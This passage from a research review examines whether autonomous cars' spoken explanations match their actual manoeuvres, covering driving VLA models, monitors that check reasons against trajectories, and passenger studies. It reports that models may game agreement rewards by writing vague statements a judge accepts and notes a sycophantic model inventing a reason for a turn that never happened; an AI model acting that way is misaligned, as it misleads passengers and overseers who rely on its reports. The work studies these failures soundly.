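The result also depends on whether the statement is compared with the car's plan or with its executed motion. ORION's statements about slowing or stopping conflicted with its planned trajectory in 23.8% of frames, but with its executed motion in 65.7%. For SimLingo, another driving VLA model, the conflict rate for speed was 49.3% with the plan and 21.0% with the executed motion. The two comparisons differ because a car replans continually, so the next three seconds of driving come from many successive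 plans. The passenger feels the executed motion, but the plan is the right comparison for testing whether a sentence describes a particular decision.

### Driving well without the reasoning

In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained models with some of the inputs missing. They built a dataset of about 50,000 real driving scenes, and GPT-4.1 wrote reasons to match the recorded trajectory in each one. The full model receives camera images and a text description of the car's speed, recent movements and route, then writes its reasoning followed by a trajectory.

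The table shows scores out of 100 for three-second plans. The open-loop score compares the plan with the recorded drive. The closed-loop score comes from a simulation in which the car follows its own plans.

| Version | Open-loop | Closed-loop |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 92.56 | 92.38 |
| Trained without reasoning | 92.58 | 92.60 |
| Trained without reasoning or images | 92.92 | 92.54 |
| Trained without speed, movements or route | 54.56 | 79.19 |
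| Full model, with an incompatible decision inserted | 92.39 | 92.17 |

A model without visual input performs as well as one that has visual input and generates reasoning. Song and colleagues' interpretation, which they call the Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis, is that training produces models that plan mainly by extending the car's recent motion, with the reasoning as a by-product. Reinforcement learning slightly lowered the full model's scores.

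In a more direct test, they mirrored the car's recent movements in the text description, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. The planned manoeuvre reversed direction, but in every output they inspected, the stated reasoning still correctly supported the original direction. A passenger in such a car would hear a sensible reason for turning left as the car turned right.

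Their analysis of attention supports the same conclusion. While the model generated the trajectory, 27% of its final layer's attention went to the description of the car's motion and route, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. This evidence is weak for the reasons raised in the debate about attention, and 19% is not negligible.

The KAIST team objects that training without reasoning cannot show whether a finished model uses the reasoning it writes. A model that could have learned to drive well without reasoning may still rely on it if trained with it. Song and colleagues address much of this objection by inserting decisions into the text of a model that has already been trained (last row of the table). However, if an inserted decision moved the car by half a metre, the plan might score just as well, and the score would not reveal the change.

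The benchmark is a bigger problem. If a blind model scores over 92, few situations in the test require a car to see or reason, so the test can hardly show whether reasoning would help. Song and colleagues make the same criticism of current benchmarks. They have strong evidence that the stated reason and the manoeuvre are decoupled in the models they trained, but Alpamayo 1.5's response to changes of meaning suggests that this decoupling is not inevitable.

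### The same tests for planner-based explanations

XAVI would fail the text-edit test because it generates its explanation after IGP2 has chosen the manoeuvre, so editing the explanation could not alter the trajectory. Yet its account of the lane change may be more faithful than explanations from AutoVLA or ORION, because it draws on the planner's own simulations. A test of XAVI should therefore check whether it reports those simulations correctly.

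Gyevnar and colleagues argue, without a formal proof, that the reasons XAVI states are the ones that produced the manoeuvre. XAVI represents the search as a chain of probabilities covering the other vehicles' goals, their trajectories given those goals, the ego vehicle's macro actions given those trajectories, and the resulting rewards. It takes these values from goal recognition and the completed search. They argue that, for the variables it includes, XAVI follows the steps of the search exactly and does not change, remove or add information.

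This argument about the record is good but slightly too strong. XAVI estimates the probability of a macro action from how often the search tried it, and some of those tries were only exploration. If the search tried moving left 18 times and staying in lane 12 times, XAVI would record probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which describe the search rather than the final choice. XAVI summarises each reward as a normal distribution, so the average can hide a small chance of a very long delay. It also labels each simulation's outcome, for example as a collision or a reached goal, although IGP2 has no such labels.

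The argument doesn't cover what happens to the record afterwards. Even if the record is perfect, XAVI's ranking can put the wrong behaviour first, and its grammar can join a cause to an effect that the cause did not produce.

Gyevnar and colleagues' experiments also don't show whether the stated reason produced the manoeuvre, because they compare XAVI's sentences with reference answers, as the usual tests of driving VLA models do. A stronger test would be to delete vehicle 1, rerun IGP2, and check whether the car stays in its lane and whether XAVI stops naming vehicle 1. IGP2's search involves chance, so the test would need repeated runs with and without vehicle 1 to separate the vehicle's effect from ordinary variation.

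## Making the stated reason and the manoeuvre agree

Driving VLA models do not keep a planner's record like the one XAVI uses, and *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling* found only a weak connection between their text and their trajectories. The weakest remedy is to reward a model during training when the two agree. A stricter one is to check each output for agreement while the car drives, and the strictest is to make the trajectory follow a stated decision.

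### Rewarding agreement

During reinforcement learning, developers reward the model when its stated action agrees with its trajectory. *WorkDrive* (2026), which deals with driving through roadworks, samples four answers at a time and gives a higher reward to those whose stated action matches the average curvature of their trajectory. This comparison takes little compute, but curvature alone cannot distinguish a lane change from a bend in the road.

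A reward for agreement also does not specify which of the two outputs should change. Suppose the model writes "change lane to the left" but plans to stay in the right lane. It could earn the reward either by moving left or by writing "keep lane" and leaving its plan unchanged. It could also learn to write statements that fit almost any trajectory, such as "proceed with caution".

*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) partly prevents this by rewarding the text and the trajectory separately. The model first writes an action label, such as "decelerate", and then a trajectory. One reward scores the label on whether it matches what an expert driver did. Another scores the trajectory on driving quality and on whether it carries out the label. The agreement reward adjusts only the trajectory tokens, so it does not directly train the model to change the label to fit the motion. Both outputs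 come from one network, though, so training the trajectory may still change the labels indirectly.

Before reinforcement learning, the label and trajectory agreed 91.3% of the time. Rewarding only trajectory quality lowered agreement to 88.5%, so a model's trajectories can match its labels less often even as its driving improves. Adding the agreement reward raised agreement to 98.8%, while the driving score rose only from 8.01 to 8.05. Zheng and colleagues measured agreement with the same rule they used to assign the reward, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the rule. The labels also don't mention any objects, so even perfect agreement would not give a passenger a reason for the manoeuvre.

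### Five links from the image to the motion

Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, first examined whether a model that drives better also gives better reasons. They used 200 recorded scenes to compare versions of Alpamayo from before and after reinforcement learning. A person judged whether the two versions' stated reasons differed in substance and whether each fitted the scene. The team then checked which version's trajectory was closer to the human driver's.

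Sideways error fell most reliably when the newer text was better. But trajectories also improved when both texts were equally wrong about the scene, and even when the older text was better. Foutter and colleagues call the connection between text and trajectory inconclusive, which seems right because dividing 200 scenes into six categories leaves few scenes in some of them. Better driving with an unchanged sentence could also mean that the model carries out the same manoeuvre more precisely.

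They then distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the model to produce its trajectory through the text, so that changing the text changes the action. If someone overwrites "lane keeping" with "turn right", the car must turn right, even if the images favour staying in the lane. In simplified notation,

p(trajectory | do(step k = new text), scene) = E[p(trajectory | final step)]

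where "do" means that someone has replaced step k of the text, and E averages over the later steps that the model could then write. The scene does not appear on the right, so it can affect the trajectory only through the text.

Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for a usable car, which needs more detail than the text contains. A more practical requirement would be that the text determines the manoeuvre and the images supply the details.

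Behavioural faithfulness needs only the finished outputs. Foutter and colleagues trained a vision-language model called Pinocchio to judge whether five links hold:

1. The camera image supports the scene description.
2. The scene description supports the justification.
3. The justification supports the action label.
4. The trajectory carries out the action label.
5. The trajectory fits the justification directly.

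The last link catches some errors that the fourth misses. For example, if the justification is "let the van pass, then go round the slow car", a trajectory that immediately moves left matches the label "lane change left" but contradicts the justification.

A model can pass all five checks without being mechanistically faithful. In the lane-change scene, it could describe vehicle 1 slowing, justify going round it, choose "lane change left" and move left. It would pass even if its trajectory only continued an earlier drift to the left, as in the models that Song and colleagues trained.

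Foutter and colleagues argue that, with a perfect judge, passing is necessary for faithfulness, because no link can be broken if each step really follows from the one before. This also assumes that the model reasons correctly. A model might imagine a pedestrian, write that it will stop, and stop because of what it wrote. It would fail the first link even though its text caused the manoeuvre. Pinocchio therefore tests grounding and sound reasoning as well as faithfulness.

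### Training with Pinocchio

Pinocchio learned from 40,000 examples, some of them with deliberately inserted errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled each link as consistent or inconsistent. On 100 examples that four people also labelled, Gemini agreed with the majority 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the link. Pinocchio's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent examples, was 0.87 on 250 new examples. It was lowest on the second link (0.78) and highest on the third (0.94). Gemini supplied the labels for this test too, so these figures measure how well Pinocchio reproduces Gemini's labels.

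During reinforcement learning, the driving model's reward was

reward = −ADE + Σ log cᵢ + format

where ADE is the displacement error, cᵢ is Pinocchio's probability that link i holds, and the last term rewards a correctly structured answer. The logarithm makes a single broken link expensive. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is −0.53, but if one of them falls to 0.1, it is −2.72.

Foutter and colleagues trained on US roads and tested on about 20,000 German scenes, with Gemini judging the links.

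| Training | All five links hold | Trajectory fits justification | Displacement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.7% | 43.2% | 6.117 m |
| Trajectory reward only | 43.4% | 59.1% | 4.169 m |
| General-purpose judge model | 57.5% | 64.8% | 4.282 m |
| Pinocchio | 61.4% | 71.1% | 4.324 m |

Rewarding the trajectory alone produced nearly half of the total improvement in consistency. Pinocchio added another 18 percentage points but raised displacement error by about 4%. It beat the general-purpose judge, which compares each answer with a reference, by only 3.9 points, and by 2.4 on US roads. With the general-purpose judge, 76.9% of scene descriptions matched the image, compared with 69.2% with Pinocchio. Even with Pinocchio, nearly four in ten outputs had at least one broken link.

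### Safer words, same decision

These gains may partly reflect vaguer wording. Gemini's instructions treat a justification as consistent with the trajectory if it is vague and makes no specific claim about the motion. A model could therefore improve its score by replacing "brake to a stop behind the car ahead" with "take care in the traffic". The passenger would hear an explanation that is harder to contradict but less informative, and the car's decisions would not change. Gemini also labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the final results, so the scores would probably not reveal whether the model had learned to exploit Gemini's preferences.

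Foutter and colleagues also tried a reward that is closer to mechanistic faithfulness. It favours answers whose trajectory becomes less probable when text for a different manoeuvre replaces the original. All five links then held in 43.9% of outputs, almost the same as with the trajectory reward alone. But the links don't measure whether the text controls the trajectory, so this reward may have improved faithfulness in a way the score doesn't capture. Testing this, and whether Pinocchio made the reasons more faithful, would require editing the trained models' text.

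*CausalDriveBench* gives another reason to be careful with rewards. It finds that training general-purpose models for driving lowered their accuracy on causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. It attributes the spread to the choice of rewards rather than to model size or architecture, but this explanation is tentative because the comparison involves only three general-purpose models.

A test that changes the scene is harder to pass through careful wording. Foutter and colleagues had Gemini add one hazard, such as a fire or a fallen cyclist, to each of 66 German scenes. Gemini then judged whether the text was a proper response to the hazard, whether the trajectory was, and whether the two were consistent with each other and with the hazard. The model trained with Pinocchio met the third criterion in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5.

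The 1.6-fold improvement that Foutter and colleagues describe is a difference of two scenes, which could easily be chance. The 7.6% is five scenes out of 66, and Alpamayo's 4.6% fits three out of 65, presumably because one output had no score.

The separate scores for trajectory and text are more informative. The trajectory responded properly in 21 scenes with Pinocchio, 16 with the trajectory reward alone and 10 with Alpamayo 1.5. But the Pinocchio-trained model's text properly identified the hazard in only 12. In at least nine scenes, the car reacted well to a hazard that its text did not properly identify, so a passenger would get a poor explanation of a surprising manoeuvre.

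### Checking before the car speaks

Training makes mismatches rarer but does not remove them, so a car could also check its outputs as it drives. Yu and colleagues built a monitor that does this for Alpamayo 1.5. It searches a detailed map for the route closest to the planned trajectory, then calculates how far the car would be from the centre of the lane at each point. A language model reads these distances and the stated reason, and rates their agreement from 1 to 5. A rating of 1 or 2 raises an alarm. On a road that bent to the right, for example, the monitor correctly accepted "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane", because the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it.

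With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, the monitor caught 21 of 26 mismatches and raised four false alarms on 74 matching outputs. A simpler monitor, which matched phrases with motions using fixed rules, caught nine and raised 13 false alarms. Yu and colleagues modelled those rules on the agreement check used to train Alpamayo. If their reconstruction is accurate, the poor result is not very surprising, because training would already have removed many of the mismatches that such rules can detect.

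The car produces a new plan every 100 milliseconds, which is too fast for most of the judges. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 3.75 seconds per check, long enough for about 38 plans. A faster model, Jev 1.14, took 102 milliseconds but raised 22 false alarms. Speed is essential if an alarm must stop a dangerous manoeuvre, but it matters less for explanations, because the car only has to check the sentence it is about to speak. If the check fails, the car could describe the manoeuvre without giving a reason.

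The monitor still needs a text that describes the scene correctly, and Yu and colleagues measured its accuracy only on texts that people had judged reliable. It also doesn't receive the positions of other vehicles, so it cannot reliably determine whether the car is keeping its distance. It checks the manoeuvre but not the stated cause, so it would accept "change lane to the left because of the parked car" even if the parked car was not the reason.

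A system could also try to correct a mismatch. *Do What You Say* (2025) does this for robots that handle objects, by sampling several actions and choosing the one whose predicted outcome best matches the written plan. In driving, choosing among several trajectories only helps if they differ, and MindDrive's candidates nearly always amounted to the same decision. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) instead has a driving model reconsider its stated action before generating the trajectory.

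### Binding the trajectory to a decision

The strictest remedy is to make the car plan from its stated decision. In *GRAVA* (2026), the model generates its reasoning and then a compact planner action, which a fixed procedure converts into a trajectory. This ensures that the trajectory matches the action, but the action can still differ from the reasoning.

Commit2Drive, which Zhang and colleagues published in November 2026, uses decisions expressed in language, called commitments. Each commitment combines one of four speed decisions (stop, slow down, keep speed or accelerate) with a target, such as stopping within 16 metres or slowing to 4 m/s. A fixed rule can determine the decision from any three-second trajectory. A final speed below 0.5 m/s counts as stopping. Otherwise, a change in speed of more than 1 m/s counts as slowing or accelerating, and anything smaller counts as keeping speed.

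The car makes and carries out a commitment in four steps:

1. Perception supplies short facts about the scene, and the system excludes decisions that they rule out, such as accelerating at a red light.
2. A language model chooses one of the remaining decisions and a target.
3. A lookup table, the "Maneuver Bank", and a small network convert the commitment into a numerical code.
4. The planner generates a trajectory from the code and its own information about the scene.

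Ordinary recordings contain only one trajectory per scene, so the planner could learn to ignore the code, just as a driving VLA model can learn to ignore its text. Zhang and colleagues therefore created more trajectories by keeping the driver's path and changing the speed, leaving out any that would cause a collision or break one of their traffic rules. The training scenes have 2.7 permitted decisions on average, each with its own trajectory, and only the code specifies which one the planner should produce. Without these extra trajectories, the share of plans that contradicted the commitment rose from 2% to 25%.

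On ten simulated routes, Commit2Drive's planned trajectory contradicted its commitment in 1.8% of frames, compared with 80.1% for MindDrive. When the researchers forced a different decision, Commit2Drive's trajectory followed it at least 99% of the time. This result is good evidence of mechanistic faithfulness for the speed decision, because the researchers changed the decision directly and observed the effect on the plan.

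Zhang and colleagues state that the agreement is "learned and not guaranteed". Commit2Drive does not reject a trajectory that breaks its commitment, although the fixed rule could detect the mismatch. Rejecting such trajectories would guarantee agreement for every plan the car accepts, but the car would then need a safe fallback for when no plan passes.

Even a guarantee for each plan would not cover the executed motion, because replanning made that motion differ from the commitment in 52.4% of frames. "I'm slowing down" could accurately describe the current plan and be out of date a second later. To explain a whole manoeuvre, the car would have to summarise a series of commitments.

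Commit2Drive takes slightly longer per step than MindDrive, 260 milliseconds compared with 246. Its driving score was 78.5 out of 100, while MindDrive scored 73.2 on the same computer. However, MindDrive's published score is 78.0, so the benefit for driving may be slight. The agreement figures come from Commit2Drive before reinforcement learning, when it scored 76.5.

A bigger limitation is that commitments cover only speed. The path follows the navigation command, so Commit2Drive could commit to slowing behind vehicle 1 but not to moving left around it. Zhang and colleagues say the same method could cover path decisions, but they leave this extension for future work.

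### A commitment does not name its cause

A commitment contains a decision and a number, but not the object given as the reason. "Slow to 4 m/s because of vehicle 1" and "slow to 4 m/s because of the parked car" produce the same code and therefore the same trajectory. The manoeuvre would match the commitment in both cases, even if the parked car had nothing to do with the decision.

To check the cause, researchers would have to test how the language model chose the commitment. They could erase vehicle 1 from both the camera images and the perception facts, then see whether the model still commits to slowing down. Commit2Drive would make the result easy to interpret, because the model's answer is one of four decisions and a target. Removal would still have its usual problem, because a second slow car could produce the same commitment.

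The cause is easier to establish when a fixed rule makes the decision. Zhang and colleagues added one rule for red lights and another for imminent collisions. Either rule can issue a commitment in place of the language model. In one test, the rules decided 28% of the steps, and the trajectory followed them in 7,372 of 7,375 cases. With both rules active, the driving score on the ten routes fell from 53.1 to 51.6. If the red-light rule stops the car, "I stopped because the light is red" names the condition that triggered the decision. Such explanations require a suitable rule, and a rule for changing lanes around a slow car would be more complicated than one for stopping at a red light.

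## What explanations do for passengers, and what cars tell them now

An explanation that names the right cause may still not help the passenger much. It might reassure them or help them predict what the car will do next, but it might also distract or worry them. Researchers usually study these effects with videos or simulated rides, and they ask about trust more often than they check what people have understood.

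### Ratings and trust

Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA's explanations in two online surveys of people in the United States. In the first, 54 people watched animations of the four IGP2 scenarios and explained the autonomous vehicle's behaviour in their own words. In the second, 200 people rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they saw ten explanations chosen at random from a pool of 30, which contained five from CEMA and the 25 human explanations with the highest quality ratings.

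The average rating was about 3.3. People rated the human explanations 0.16 points lower than CEMA's, a difference that could be due to chance. The survey showed CEMA's explanations in bold half the time. When it did not, the gap was 0.22 points, which was statistically significant. CEMA's rather bare sentences therefore did at least as well as the best efforts of ordinary people. But those people had seen only an animation and had to guess the vehicle's reasons, and the ratings measure only plausibility.

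Half of the 200 participants answered questions about their trust in autonomous vehicles before they read any explanations, and the other half answered afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher in the second group (p < 0.05). Previous experience of automated vehicles made three times as much difference. The 0.11-point difference is also hard to attribute to CEMA, because five out of six explanations in the pool came from people, and a participant would have read fewer than two of CEMA's per scenario on average.

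Gyevnar and colleagues report that people who rated CEMA's explanations highly also trusted autonomous vehicles more (an effect of 0.35), while ratings of the human explanations had no clear effect (0.12). But each estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so the difference between them could be due to chance. People who already trusted the technology may also have rated the explanations more generously.

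More trust is not always an improvement, because an explanation that raised trust equally in a car that drives well and one that drives badly would leave the bad car's passengers worse off. Trust is well placed if people trust the good car more than the bad one. The survey did not compare good and bad driving, so its results don't show whether explanations made trust better placed.

### Correcting a mistaken idea of the car

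Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, examined whether explanations could correct people's beliefs. They used an experimental neural planner from Motional, a self-driving company. It generates 146 candidate trajectories, scores each on how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the highest. Their method, CW-Net, replaces the network's final scoring layer with two new parts:

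1. A classifier rates how well the scene and the trajectory fit each of eight or ten concepts, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist".
2. A new layer scores the trajectory using only those ratings.

Training pushes the ratings to match labelled scenes and the scores to favour the trajectories the original planner would have chosen. The rest of the network stays the same. The final score depends only on the ratings, so the explanation on the dashboard comes from the decision process itself. In simulation, CW-Net performed within 1% of the original planner on every measure.

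The concepts are types of situation, so a passenger would not learn which stopped vehicle the car was approaching. The names are also unreliable, because the classifier found 77% of the cases where a concept applied but was right only 23% of the time when it reported one. A rating can therefore be faithful, meaning that it affected the choice, and still have a misleading name.

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and tested it on private ground with an experienced safety driver. In three situations, the driver misunderstood what the planner was doing.

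- **Stopping near a drop-off zone.** The driver thought the car was stopping for the zone, but the display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, the rating fell and the car drove on.
- **Stopping beside a traffic cone.** The driver blamed the cone. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was no such vehicle. The team removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place again.
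- **Stopping for a cyclist.** The car always stopped safely, but the rating for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds.

The first case used a simpler version of CW-Net, whose classifier runs alongside the original planner without affecting it. The explanation was therefore post-hoc, but moving the car was a fair test of it.

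In the cyclist case, a later analysis found that the planner had no suitable input for cyclists and had chosen trajectories that would have hit this one. A separate set of safety rules had stopped the car. The explanation "I stopped because of the cyclist" would have been true of the car as a whole but would have hidden a dangerous fault in the planner.

Kenny and colleagues showed videos of the three situations to 120 people online to see whether they would react as the driver had. One group received CW-Net's explanations. The other read only that the car had learned to drive from human experts. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. The average was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a large effect.

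This shows a change in belief. The only behaviour that changed was the safety driver's, and a robotaxi passenger has no equivalent of switching on self-driving at a lower speed. The comparison also doesn't show whether faithfulness made the difference, because any explanation that named a specific cause other than the driver's, even a false one, might have lowered agreement. A third group given plausible but false explanations would have settled this.

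### When the explanation is wrong

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) gave people false explanations as well as accurate ones. Their 232 participants watched short simulated drives in which the car explained its actions aloud and on the dashboard. Each person saw nine drives three times, with a different explanation each time. In one drive, the car braked for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version named a cyclist instead, and the third also described the car as merging right.

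| Average rating, 0 to 10 | Accurate | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

Participants also chose between relying on the car and taking control themselves. They relied on the car 36.5% of the time when the explanation was accurate, 24.3% when it gave a wrong reason, and 16.0% when it also misstated the action. Confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if the action it falsely stated would have caused an accident.

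Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell even though the driving never changed. The drop is reasonable if passengers treat the explanation as evidence of what the car perceives, since a car that takes a pedestrian for a cyclist may make worse mistakes. If a separate language model introduced the error, the driving system may be fine, but a passenger can't know that.

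All these errors were visible. Participants could see that there was no cyclist, and watching the same drive three times must have made the mistake more obvious. The unfaithful reason about the parked car contains no visible error. Kaufman and colleagues cite a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. A company that relied on passengers' complaints to improve its explanations would therefore correct the visible errors but not the unfaithful reasons.

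Vague wording can hide even the visible errors. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) gave 39 people three simulated rides in a virtual-reality headset, each about four minutes long. On one ride, the explanations used only general words such as "vehicle", "road user" and "traffic sign". The other two rides had specific explanations, some of which contained perception errors, such as calling a car a van. One of these rides had errors in 1 of its 22 explanations, and the other in 12 of 24. The errors never affected the driving.

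| Average rating, 1 to 7 | Vague | Specific, few errors | Specific, many errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling of safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |

People felt about as safe with vague explanations as with specific ones that were nearly all correct. They were significantly more anxious on the ride with many errors than on either of the other rides. Participants could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe. They pressed it an average of 4.9 times on the ride with many errors, 2.3 times on the ride with vague explanations and 1.6 times on the ride with few errors.

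The vague ride would have felt much the same however poor the car's perception was. The car could say "Stopping because of the traffic sign on my lane" whether it had recognised a red light or thought the light was switched off. Passengers on the third ride had good reason to be anxious, because the car misdescribed half of what it mentioned and they couldn't tell that the errors were harmless. Omeiza and colleagues ask whether passengers need to hear about a mistake as minor as taking a van for a bus. Passengers probably don't, but a company that chose its wording only for comfort would have little reason to be specific about anything. Omeiza and colleagues also cite research in which placebo explanations, which give people no real information, had benefits similar to those of real ones.

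### When to speak, and how much to tell

*From the Head or the Heart?*, a paper on trust and explanation, summarises earlier experiments in which people trusted a car more when it explained an action beforehand than when it explained it afterwards or not at all. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) cites a study by Haspiel and colleagues that found the same preference.

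A car has time to explain a lane change in advance, but it can explain emergency braking only afterwards. An advance explanation is also partly a prediction. If the car announces that it is moving left because the car ahead is slowing, and the car ahead then speeds up, the planner may cancel the manoeuvre. The passenger may then take the announcement for a mistake, even though it was faithful when they heard it.

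Passengers do not want constant commentary. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite a test on real roads by Kim, Yeo and colleagues, in which people preferred explanations in critical and risky traffic to continuous information. Koo and colleagues found that continuous explanations could be a mental burden for drivers who still have to supervise the car. Passengers have no such duty, but they may be reading or talking, which *When2Talk* (2026) notes changes how people receive explanations.

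Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, played videos of a simulated journey with three levels of sound and speech to 35 participants, 12 of whom were blind or partially sighted. The lowest level gave only safety information. The middle level added what the car was doing and how the journey was going, and the highest also described landmarks and the surroundings at the destination. Trust was higher at the middle level than at the lowest, but the highest level brought little further benefit. Blind and partially sighted participants often preferred the middle level.

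Most of these messages are about the route, so the study is better evidence for giving passengers a moderate amount of information than for giving them explanations. One message did explain that the car was stopping because an accident had closed the road and it had to wait for the oncoming lane to clear. But when the car stopped suddenly for pedestrians, it only played a sound. A sighted passenger could look up and see the pedestrians, but a blind passenger would learn only that something had happened, not the type and position of the object, which matter most to them.

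The blind and partially sighted people interviewed for *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025) mostly wanted to choose when to listen. "We want the information on demand. We don't want it constantly," one of them said. Another found constant information stressful. The paper recommends that the car announce only what passengers can act on and provide the rest when they ask.

When a car answers questions on demand, a passenger's question may contain a mistake. Atakishiyev and colleagues give the example of a passenger who asks why the car is turning left when it is turning right. They note that people with visual impairments may ask such questions because they cannot easily see the scene. The answer should first correct the passenger and then explain the right turn. A language model that tends to agree with users could instead make up a reason for a left turn.

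The kind of detail matters as well as the amount. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations that named only broad actions, such as a turn or a lane change, had little effect on drivers' trust. They conclude that explanations need finer detail, such as relative position or acceleration. Kaufman and colleagues describe a study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers drove more safely when they heard both what the car was doing and why, but preferred to hear only why. People evidently don't always prefer what helps them, which is a reason for caution about every preference reported here.

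### A convincing reason or silence

A car that stops suddenly without explanation may frighten its passengers. In a survey for *What's Happening* (2025), 21 of 30 people felt uneasy when they could not understand an autonomous vehicle's behaviour, and 27 expected to trust it much more if it could explain itself. *To Explain or Not to Explain* (2020) asked people where they would sit in different cars. Among those who changed seats once the autonomous car offered explanations, 83.3% did so because they felt relieved. In both studies people were guessing how they would feel, and the 83.3% excludes everyone who stayed in the same seat. Still, the results agree with Gu and colleagues' finding that detailed written explanations kept robotaxi passengers' sense of safety steady during incidents.

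A sensible reason is not necessarily better than none, because it may be false. One participant in the *What's Happening* survey gave "the car turned left to avoid colliding with a parked car" as an example of an explanation that helps people understand and trust the vehicle, but it would have sounded just as helpful if the parked car had not affected the turn.

Kenny and colleagues' traffic cone example shows how a plausible but false explanation can do harm. The car stopped because it detected a vehicle that did not exist, but the experienced safety driver blamed the cone. A language model explaining the stop from the video would quite likely have done the same. The passenger would have been satisfied, and nobody would have reported the fault. The faithful explanation, "I stopped because I detected a stopped vehicle ahead", might well alarm a passenger looking at an empty road, but it would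 give them a good reason to report the fault or end the ride.

Neither Kaufman and colleagues nor Omeiza and colleagues included a ride without explanations, so their results cannot show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none. A better experiment would give passengers the same sudden stop, followed by no explanation, the car's actual reason or a plausible false one, and then ask them to predict what the car would do in a similar scene. Their predictions should differ depending on whether the reason was true or false, though their trust ratings probably would not.

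When the planner's record does not support a reason for a sudden stop, the car could still say, "That was a sudden stop. The road ahead is clear now, and we'll move off in a moment." This shows the passenger that the system has registered the stop. The message makes no claim about the cause, and the car can check it against its sensors and its plan. This seems clearly better than guessing at a reason or staying silent.

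### What cars tell passengers now

Waymo's newest robotaxis have a voice assistant, but it cannot explain their driving. In July, Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced "Gemini in Waymo", which uses Google's AI model Gemini. *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that it was available to all riders in Waymo's Ojai vehicles by late August. Passengers press a button to talk to the assistant, which can change the temperature, give information about the journey and answer general questions. It can send the car a request to pull over, but it cannot otherwise control the car's movement and has no access to real-time driving data. Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes it as entirely independent of the Waymo Driver, the system that drives the car.

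An earlier version had explicit rules about explanations. In December 2025, Gülen (2025) reported that the researcher Jane Manchun Wong had found the instructions for the unreleased assistant in the code of Waymo's app. Wong published the instructions, which run to more than 1,200 lines, in *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*. The assistant must never "speculate on, explain, confirm, deny, or comment on" what the Waymo Driver is doing. If a passenger questions a manoeuvre, it has to decline to answer, offer a general statement about safety and direct any complaint to the app.

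If a nervous passenger remarks that another vehicle seems close, the assistant should acknowledge the feeling, then assure them that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees. The passenger would hear this whether the gap was wide or dangerously small. The reply is close to a placebo explanation because it contains nothing about the event that prompted the remark.

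The refusal to give reasons is easier to defend. An assistant without driving data could only guess why the car changed lane, and the guess would sound convincing. The same instructions also forbid it to invent an answer when it lacks the data it needs. But the lack of data is a design choice, since Waymo's driving system uses explicit objects that an assistant could report.

The released assistant may follow different rules, and at least one has changed. It can now ask the car to pull over for a passenger, whereas the earlier version could only direct the passenger to a button.

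The instructions that Wong found also mention a "CarView" on Waymo's in-car screen, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives. Kaufman and colleagues cite Tesla as another company that has put a communication interface in its cars. In the lane-change scene, a picture like CarView could show a passenger that the car had detected the van, but not that vehicle 1 was the reason for the manoeuvre and the parked car was irrelevant.

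People outside the car sometimes get more of an explanation than its passengers do. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a display on top of Waymo's vehicles that signals to pedestrians that the car is yielding. It also shows drivers behind the car a single symbol meaning that a pedestrian is crossing, so they can tell why the car has stopped.

*A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis* (Deng and He, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 people in China who had ridden in robotaxis, most of them with Baidu's Apollo Go and a few with Pony.ai or WeRide, and on 22 rides the researchers took themselves. Passengers liked the clear routes and prices but described gaps in their knowledge of how the cars operated and wanted feedback that explained it. Some found the cars too cautious, though a passenger who cannot see why a car is waiting may well mistake a justified wait for excessive caution. All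 18 interviewees were under 30 and had chosen to use the service, so more nervous people may want more explanation.

### Legal duties and records for investigators

Governments have so far concentrated on who may operate these services and who is responsible for them, rather than on whether a car must tell passengers why it braked. Deng and He describe the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 as a national framework for authorisation and liability. Germany changed its road traffic law in 2021 to allow vehicles without a human driver in approved areas. In the United States, the federal government oversees vehicle safety standards and the states regulate testing and passenger services. China issues permits city by city.

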